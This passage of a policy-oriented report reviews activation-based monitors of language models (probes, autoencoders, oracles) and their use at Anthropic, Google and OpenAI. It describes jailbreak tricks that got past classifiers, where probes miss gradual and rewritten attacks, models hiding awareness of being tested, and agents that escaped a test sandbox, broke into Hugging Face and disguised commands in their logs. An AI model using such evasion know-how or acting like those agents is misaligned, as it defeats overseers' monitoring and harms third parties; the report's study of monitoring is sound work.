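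If small shifts can break a monitor, a 5% drift threshold is far too high for deciding when to check it. It would be safer to retest every probe on fresh labelled examples whenever the underlying model changes at all. A company could use drift readings to decide which probes to test first.

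## Experiments on reading specific states from activations

A drift score measures how far a model's representations have moved, but an official who suspects that a model invents facts or recognises when it is being tested needs a tool that detects that particular state. Researchers have built three main kinds: linear probes, sparse autoencoders, and models that translate activations into sentences. All three can detect information that a model's answers omit. They make different mistakes, and for some of the most important states, nobody has known correct answers to check their results against.

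### Linear probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so the quality of the labels limits how good the probe can be. Tillman and Mossing worked with a version of GPT-4o. They used experts' labels for violence and harassment, and a public set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. For hallucination, a model's invention of facts, they used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI selected to be hard for GPT-4o. They sampled five answers to each question and had a language model grade them against the answer key. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right all five times or wrong all five times, then trained probes on 80% of the material and tested them on the rest.

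The researchers compared ordinary probes with prompted probes. For a prompted probe, the software adds a question to the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", runs the model again, and gives the probe the activations at the last token. The second run takes extra computation, but the question probably makes the model gather information from the whole passage at that token. They also tried asking the model the question directly and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

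The prompted probe generally did best when there were few labelled examples. With enough examples, all the probes could use GPT-4o's activations to separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than asking the model did, and on SimpleQA they did so by a wide margin. A monitor for invented facts would be valuable, because a wrong date reads as fluently as the right one. But it would also have to handle questions that the model gets right three times out of five, which the experiment left out.

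The case is weaker for violence and harassment. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller model, trained for moderation on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods. A company that already has a good moderation model might therefore gain little from a probe for violence. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticize many papers on model internals for lacking rigorous comparisons with alternatives such as a separate moderation model. A regulator should ask for such a comparison before requiring a probe.

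### Sparse autoencoders

Each entry in an activation vector usually helps to represent many concepts at once, which makes the vector hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector h as a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = TopK(W₁h + b₁), h′ = W₂f + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the gap ‖h − h′‖² and needs no labels. The autoencoder for GPT-4o had about 512,000 entries and kept 64 of them at each token. Tillman and Mossing trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of chat.

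Each entry in f is called a feature. To find out what a feature represents, people or a language model read the passages where its value is highest and label it, for example, "insults". The labels can be wrong even if the gap between h and h′ is small, because a small gap shows only that the features preserve most of the activation. To check a label, researchers have to collect passages that contain the concept and count how often the feature responds.

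This check matters because of absorption, one of several faults that Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. In absorption, a feature that seems to represent a concept fails to respond to some examples of it, often because a narrower feature responds instead. For example, a "medication" feature might stay at zero for a passage about insulin because the autoencoder has a separate insulin feature. Someone who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the passage had nothing to do with medication.

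A monitor can ignore the labels and use the features as inputs to a probe. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest value in a passage, kept the 1,000 features that best separated the two classes, and trained a probe on those. With plenty of examples, this probe did about as well as the prompted one and generally better than the ordinary one, and it didn't require a second run of the model. For harassment, ten features were enough for a competitive result.

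The advantage was less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In two of the four tests across languages and formats, the probe using the autoencoder's features generalised worse than an ordinary one. Prompted probes generalised at least as well as ordinary ones in all four tests.

Later evidence has not much strengthened the case for sparse autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) gave an automated auditor various tools for investigating a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the auditor's success rate. They revealed features for individual quirks of the model, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive behind them.

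### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how it works. Software runs the target model, the one under examination, on some text and saves an activation vector v. It then gives the oracle a prompt with a placeholder and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the saved vector to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

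h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so that activations from different layers are equally strong. The oracle then generates its answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind were questions about the target model's instructions, such as what tone it was told to use. The second were yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

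To check the oracle's answers, the researchers used models in which other researchers had planted secrets. Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B hinted at a word it had been trained never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. When a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions, the oracle identified them 59% of the time, against 52%. But a black-box method did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

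An oracle can answer correctly without reading a hidden state. Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so the oracle may reconstruct that text and guess from it, as any reader could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. To discourage it during training, they had a language model split the target's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second half that was hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received only the first half's activations.

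Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 represents guessing. The new oracle was less vague but still often invented details. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, the previous oracle was right only 50% of the time, yet its AUROC was 0.83. It nearly always answered "No", but it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, a useful signal that its answers alone didn't show.

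Asking repeatedly can filter out some made-up answers. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then sampled ten answers and accepted a word only if at least 80% of them agreed. Only 19.4% of cases met this threshold, but in those the answer was right 94.3% of the time. This is useful for generating leads, but because most cases yield no answer, an investigator could not take the absence of one as a sign that the model has no secret.

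An oracle may not be worth the extra effort when the question is fixed and there are plenty of labeled examples. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle further on specific tasks, but it consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike an oracle, a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without anyone having to think of the right question. It consists of two language models, both copied from the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a short description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. If the description captures the information in the activation, the recovered vector should be close to the original.

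Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, focusing on what a language model would need in order to predict the next word. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that gave a smaller reconstruction error. The usual score is

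fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations).

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions lost between 20% and 40% of the variance. The lost variance could include minor directions that matter for safety.

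The training does not reward descriptions for being true. The verbaliser makes false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, it named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Its claims about general themes were more reliable than its claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and use other methods to check what they find.

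This method worked well in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the other language long before the model used it, and often before the prompt gave any good reason to. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is strong evidence for the method because the researchers could confirm the explanation from the training data, without using activations.

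### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Researchers cannot confirm readings of evaluation awareness in the same way. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not attempt blackmail and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the verbaliser's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

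To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each, and had a language model judge whether it mentioned a test. If any of the 50 did, the response counted as aware. Two of the authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. They could not look up what the model believed, so they ran three indirect checks:

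- They compared tests with real use. Awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. In transcripts of employees' coding sessions, it was 4%.
- They steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, although several of the differences were within the noise.

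The results all point the same way, but each check has a weakness. The 4% rate for coding sessions comes from 2 of 50 transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be about 1% to 13%, and an evaluation just above 5% might not differ from ordinary use. Steering adds a "test" direction to the activations that the verbaliser then reads, so this check partly shows that the verbaliser can detect what the researchers added. Rewriting a prompt changes its format as well as its realism. One description that counted as aware had the model working through a "GPQA-style question", a reference to a well-known science benchmark. A model could notice that resemblance without concluding that it was being tested.

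The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If tokens were independent, a response type flagged 4% of the time with 50 tokens would be flagged about 34% of the time with 500. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own writing, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens covered so little of a response several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is suited to comparing evaluations or conditions, not to estimating how often a model believes it is in a test.

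Natural language autoencoders take too much computation to monitor everyday traffic. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 500,000 tokens. A probe would need only one small calculation per token. A company could run a probe on all traffic and generate descriptions only for the conversations it flags.

### Words a model is ready to use

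The Jacobian lens translates an activation into a list of words without training another language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July. They measure how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would change the vectors at the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. Then

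word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where h is the activation, norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into words. Softmax turns the results into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to use now or later.

In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed the words "fake" and "fictional" when the model had not written that the situation was staged. In a model that researchers had trained to score well on faulty grading systems, the lens showed words including "reward" and "bias". In another model, which tended to write malicious code, it showed words including "secretly" and "trick".

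Gurnee and colleagues also removed the representations associated with being tested, which could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This is better evidence than the words alone because it connects the reading with what the model does. It doesn't show why the behaviour changed, since Anthropic's innocent explanation for Opus 4.6 could apply here too.

The lens covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable, and in the last few it mainly shows the next word. The paper's main finding is that the representations a model can put into words are a small part of its processing, and that it can write fluently and make many inferences without them. Monitoring with the lens might therefore miss a harmful habit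 that operated outside those representations.

### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the clinical experiment that Konrad and colleagues cited to argue that understanding a model does not give control over it. Basu and colleagues gave two models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard. Doctors had agreed that 144 of the cases did. Half of the cases were written by doctors for the study, and the other half were anonymised messages from patients in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes.

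Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 35% of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 45.1%. Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's detection rate from the probe's AUROC and report the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

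They then tried to close the gap by changing activations while the models wrote their answers. The table shows the strongest result for each method and one random control.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features in a sparse autoencoder | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
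| Shifting one layer towards the activations of detected hazards | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same idea at the layer where the probe worked best | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling's named concepts were no better than random ones for control. The sparse autoencoder had 3,695 features significantly linked to hazards, but raising the top 20 changed none of the results. It was small and trained on about 63,000 activations from the same 400 cases, so a larger one might do better. Even the best method left 76% of Qwen's missed hazards uncorrected, and it needed strong steering. At a lower strength, it corrected five missed hazards but lost five correct answers.

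This is good evidence against a rule that assumes a company can fix a fault while the system is in use once it has found the fault in the activations. Basu and colleagues want regulators to demand proof that a tool detects and corrects errors. But they tested only changes made while the model was running, and retraining the model on the cases it missed might work better.

The 53-point gap is less reliable because it comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different measure. An AUROC of 0.982 does not mean that the probe caught 98.2% of hazards. Accuracy is easier to compare: the probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly, compared with about 70% for Qwen's answers. Qwen's detection rate was also understated because the scoring software looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice that was worded differently. With a better list of phrases,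 Qwen's detection rate rose to 73% and the reported gap shrank to 25 points.

The probe's score may partly reflect how the cases were assembled. Hazards made up 66% of the doctor-written cases but only 6% of the real messages, so a classifier that only told the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also scored 0.964 at the model's first layer, where the activations reflect little more than individual words. Much of what Basu and colleagues call the model's knowledge may therefore be visible in the vocabulary of the cases, and an ordinary text classifier might also find it.

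The experiment is encouraging for detection but leaves the main questions open. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. To justify this for the hospital's triage assistant, someone would have to test the probe only on real messages, at a fixed false alarm rate, and compare it with a text classifier. The study contains only 12 real messages with a hazard, too few to show whether a probe would catch nearly all such messages or only most.

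### No answer key for deception

Known examples of deception are hard to obtain because a false statement is deceptive only if the model represents it as false and produces it in order to mislead. Researchers can instead plant a secret or a motive in a model and test whether their instrument detects it. They then know the correct answer, but the planted state may be unusually easy to read. To reduce that risk, Karvonen and colleagues trained the secret-keeping models for two of their three tasks on data that was 90% ordinary chat. They still could not show that deception arising on its own in a large model would look like planted deception.

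Some states may also have no description in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger, even though other methods can detect the trigger inside it. Oracles, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens could miss such a state. A probe could find it, but only if there were examples to train it on. Monitors can also become less reliable when developers optimise a model against them.

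### Choosing a layer and keeping up with new versions

Every method's results depend on which layer of the model it reads, and the best layer varies. Tillman and Mossing's probes worked best about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o. Bauer and colleagues' oracle worked best at 62% of the depth of Qwen3-8B, and better still when it read five neighbouring layers together. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, an autoencoder just before the middle of the model revealed the hidden motive, while another, two thirds of the way through, revealed specific quirks but not the motive. A regulator that specified one layer in a rule would sometimes choose the wrong one. If the company chose the layer, it could pick one where a problem didn't show, so it should have to report results from several.

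A new model version can require new instruments. The entries of an activation vector have no fixed meaning across separately trained models, so a probe trained on one model is useless on another trained from scratch. The company can reuse the labelled passages, but it has to collect new activations, retrain the probe and reset the alarm threshold. This takes little compute for a probe but much more for a natural language autoencoder. For one trained on Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours.

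Fine-tuned versions of one model are more alike than different models are. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an original model and used it on fine-tuned versions without retraining. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer between versions, but did not study it carefully. This could spare a company from retraining the instrument after every small update, though the company would still need to retest it.

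### Analyses that others cannot reproduce

Lan and colleagues open their call for auditable interpretability with two peer-reviewed papers that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. A regulator who relied on either paper alone could not have known that its explanation was only partly right. According to Lan and colleagues, seemingly minor choices, such as which comparison prompt to use or whether to measure a model's raw scores or its probabilities, can change which components of the model appear to matter.

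One group proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work, and could revise their posts at any time. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors, and software would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. The group compares this with medicine, where the GRADE system rates the certainty of evidence. The proposal doesn't include a finished standard, and the group says nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until it has been tested in practice. A regulator who wanted to require internal readings now would therefore have no accepted protocol to cite.

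Closed models make the problem worse, because most of these methods need weights and activations that outsiders lack. Even behaviour can be hard to reproduce. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.6 was given instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but descriptions of its activations did mention the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that small details of the prompt can change the result, and that it does not seem to replicate through the public API. They have released their code and several autoencoders for open models, so others can test the method, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's readings of Opus 4.6.

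An auditor with access could still run some basic checks without waiting for a standard. Lan and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis on a model with random weights, or with shuffled labels, to confirm that the result disappears. They also recommend changing the activation to see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

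## Internal monitors that companies already run

Laboratory experiments can show that a probe distinguishes two sets of examples, but not how much it costs to run on millions of conversations, which conversations a company leaves unmonitored, or how often it blocks people with harmless questions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all used activation-reading classifiers outside the laboratory, but some have published much more about the results than others.

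| Company | What the activation classifiers look for | Where they run | Results from real use | Results from tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refusals, escalations and computing cost | Resistance to attack |
| Google | Misuse for cyberattacks | Versions of Gemini open to users | None | Error rates on nine sets of prompts |
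| OpenAI | Misbehaviour by the model itself | Training and evaluations with tools, and all of Astra's tool use | An estimate of cost | None |

### The cost of checking every token

A probe needs far less computation than a separate text classifier because it reads activations the model has already produced. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the computation required in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. For a model with 46 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A fairly small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

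Anthropic combines the two in a cascade. A cheap monitor checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to an expensive classifier, which helps decide whether to block them. The average cost per exchange is

cost = a + e × b,

where a is the cost of the cheap monitor, b is the cost of the expensive one, and e is the share of exchanges that the cheap monitor escalates.

In Anthropic's first cascade, both monitors were text classifiers. The cheap one cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The average cost was therefore 1/3 + 0.10, or about 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything, and the cheap classifier accounted for 77% of that average. Anthropic then replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, which cost almost nothing to run and escalated 5.5% of traffic. This lowered the average cost to about 5.5%,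 an eightfold reduction that matches the one Anthropic reports.

The drawback of a cascade is that the more compute-intensive classifier never runs on an attack that the probe misses. Operators therefore set the probe's threshold low. They can tolerate many false alarms because each one triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

### Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic built these classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. An earlier version checked the prompt and the response separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, or by telling the model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the prompt. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic looked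 for ways to reduce the cost.

| System | What it reads | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Text | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Text | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Text | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
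| Cascade with a probe | Activations and text | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The text cascade reduced the exchange classifier's computing cost by a factor of 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated classifier in the second stage, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including screening. Adding the probe brought the total reduction to about fortyfold.

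The probe has to score every token as the model writes, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two conversations opened with the same innocent chemistry question and only one went on to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Anthropic's researchers instead gave most of the training weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the opening had little effect on training.

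They also averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens before applying the sigmoid, so that a single odd word does not set off the alarm. For example, if one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25, which the sigmoid turns into 0.22. Probes trained without these two changes let more attacks through.

For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the text classifier 45%. The combination worked better than either alone or a pair of text classifiers, because the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes. This is some of the best evidence that activations can improve a good text monitor. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

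In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system processes real requests without affecting the responses users receive. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the full system marked about 500 for refusal. The company does not report how many of the 500 came from people seeking help with weapons, but even if none did, the false alarm rate was only about 0.05%. At the 5% false alarm rate used in Raju's drift experiment, the system would have refused 50,000 of every million queries.

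In laboratory tests on stored attacks, a cascade with a probe could match the text classifier's robustness with a hundredth of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything. During the month of real traffic, with the threshold Anthropic chose, the cascade used about an eighteenth of the compute that running the classifier on everything would have taken.

Anthropic compares its 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system, but the two figures measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the 0.38% as the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, and one conversation can contain many queries. The table's 0.073% is a fairer baseline. Adding the probe raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

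Traffic figures cannot show which attacks a monitor missed, so the evidence on robustness comes from people whom Anthropic rewarded for breaking the system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack extracted answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The system with the probe had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but testers found only one. If that system were as vulnerable as the text cascade, and discoveries occurred at random, testers would still have found one or none about 48% of the time. The data support the claim that the probe saved a great deal of money without an obvious loss of security, but they are too limited to show that it made the system more secure.

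### Google's probes on unfamiliar prompts

Google DeepMind has published more about how probes fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training data, including very long prompts, conversations that gradually turned malicious, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

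The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens, so it missed malicious requests in long prompts. If a malicious request of 50 tokens, each scoring 10, is followed by 899,950 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt contains more tokens that might score high by chance. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

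The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments averages the scores over ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares it with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked to classify the prompts from their text.

| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed gradual attacks | Missed rewritten attacks |
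|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Average with learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The new design nearly solved the problem of length without training on long prompts, which would have made training 22 times more expensive. It still missed a quarter of the gradual attacks and over 40% of the rewritten ones. Gemini missed about half as many of each, though its error rates were still high. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

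A cascade helped here too. The researchers used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error overlap, so more data could change the ranking.

These error rates also depend on how the developer weighs false alarms against missed attacks. When setting the alarm threshold, Google's researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and the company wants to avoid blocking its users. A regulator more concerned about missed attacks could set a lower threshold on the same probe and would get quite different error rates. A rule that required "a probe" without specifying acceptable error rates would let the company decide how to weigh the two mistakes.

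Google now runs misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment. They give no results from live traffic, and the probes in service may differ from those in the table. Their false alarm figures probably reflect real use better than their figures for missed attacks, because many of the harmless prompts came from Google's users, while language models generated the gradual and rewritten attacks. The study covers only what users send to Gemini, whereas Anthropic's probe continues to score the exchange as Claude answers.

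### What OpenAI's 20% pays for

Anthropic and Google use probes to catch people misusing a model, while OpenAI uses them to catch misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes activation classifiers that run on every token the model generates. The classifiers escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

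OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring for all tool use. Astra's system card describes a monitor of text and actions, which is probably the later part of the same system. If so, activation classifiers also run on that traffic.

OpenAI puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model to generate output). If a training run used 1,000 GPU-hours to generate the model's actions, monitoring would take about 200 more. The figure covers the whole system and varies considerably between types of work. OpenAI does not break it down, but probes need so little computation that the investigators must account for most of it. The 20% is therefore a poor estimate of the compute needed to run a probe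 on all customer traffic, and Anthropic's figures are a better guide.

The 20% figure for monitoring is not a share of OpenAI's total computing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. A spokesperson said the cost relates to internal research and customers will not pay for it.

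Press reports have often confused the activation classifiers with chain-of-thought monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* merges the two in the phrase "token-level chain-of-thought monitoring". OpenAI contributed to the confusion by announcing its activation classifiers under the heading "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring". An older OpenAI system reviews the work of internal coding agents after each session. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes this system as analysing the models' "internal reasoning", by which it means their chain of thought.

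The distinction matters to a regulator because a company that never measures activations could still truthfully say that it monitors its model's internal reasoning. OpenAI's announcement shows that the company does measure activations, but it omits which concepts the classifiers detect, how often they are wrong, and how many problems they have found that the investigators would have missed.

### The work that nobody was monitoring

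OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a serious gap in coverage. In July 2026 it was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting software flaws. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The models were running as agents, which can take actions with software tools. They escaped onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

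In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This implies that no such monitor was running on these evaluations.

A monitor might well have caught the incident by reading the agents' text, without their activations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's chain of thought: "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." The incident therefore supports monitoring more of a company's work, but only weakly supports reading activations.

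The agents' attempts to falsify their records are a better argument for monitoring activations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors use. An agent that can rewrite its command log cannot as easily rewrite its activations, because they exist on the computers that run the model, not in the sandbox where the agent works. But according to OpenAI, the agents were also very open about these deceptions in their chains of thought, so a text monitor could have caught them too.

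OpenAI's claim that it would have had a day's warning deserves some caution. When the company searched old transcripts for similar behaviour, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising what had happened. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for the system that would have raised the alert. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days but did not check the claims in the company's report.

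The false alarm rate matters because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20,000 agents, it would produce 20 false alerts in one experiment. Küsters makes a similar objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*: recognising misbehaviour in one transcript is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions.

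Someone also has to act on a monitor's alerts. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a conventional security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the company's new procedure, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That change might have prevented more harm in July than a more accurate classifier would have.

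The main model involved was never meant for release. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

### What outsiders and customers can check

Almost every figure about these monitors comes from the company that runs them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, which does not let them examine a company's internal safeguards. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents from inside the company, it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

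People with black-box access can test whether an attack gets through, as Anthropic's paid attackers did, but they cannot measure how much the probe helped stop the failed attacks or how many exchanges it escalated. To verify Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate, an auditor would need the company's logs and a sample of the flagged exchanges.

A probe's success against misuse is also weak evidence that it can detect deception, because known examples of deception are so hard to obtain. Anthropic and Google had labelled examples of misuse for training and testing, while OpenAI's monitors have the harder task of detecting misbehaviour by the model.

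Business customers know even less about these monitors than outside researchers do. The hospital with the rented triage assistant receives no activations or probe scores, and may not know whether a probe is running. If one is, it was probably trained to detect misuse involving weapons or cyberattacks, so it would not flag a missed heart attack.

An average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for some customers. A poisons unit, for example, regularly asks about toxic chemicals, and Anthropic's probe was more likely than its text classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions. The unit could measure its own rate by sending 3,000 harmless questions from its past work. At the average rate of 0.05%, it would expect one or two refusals, so 30 would mean a rate about 20 times the average. The unit could not tell whether the probe, the text classifier or the model's own training had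 caused a refusal. It also could not count the questions that the probe had escalated and the system had then allowed, because those answers would look the same as any others.

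## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

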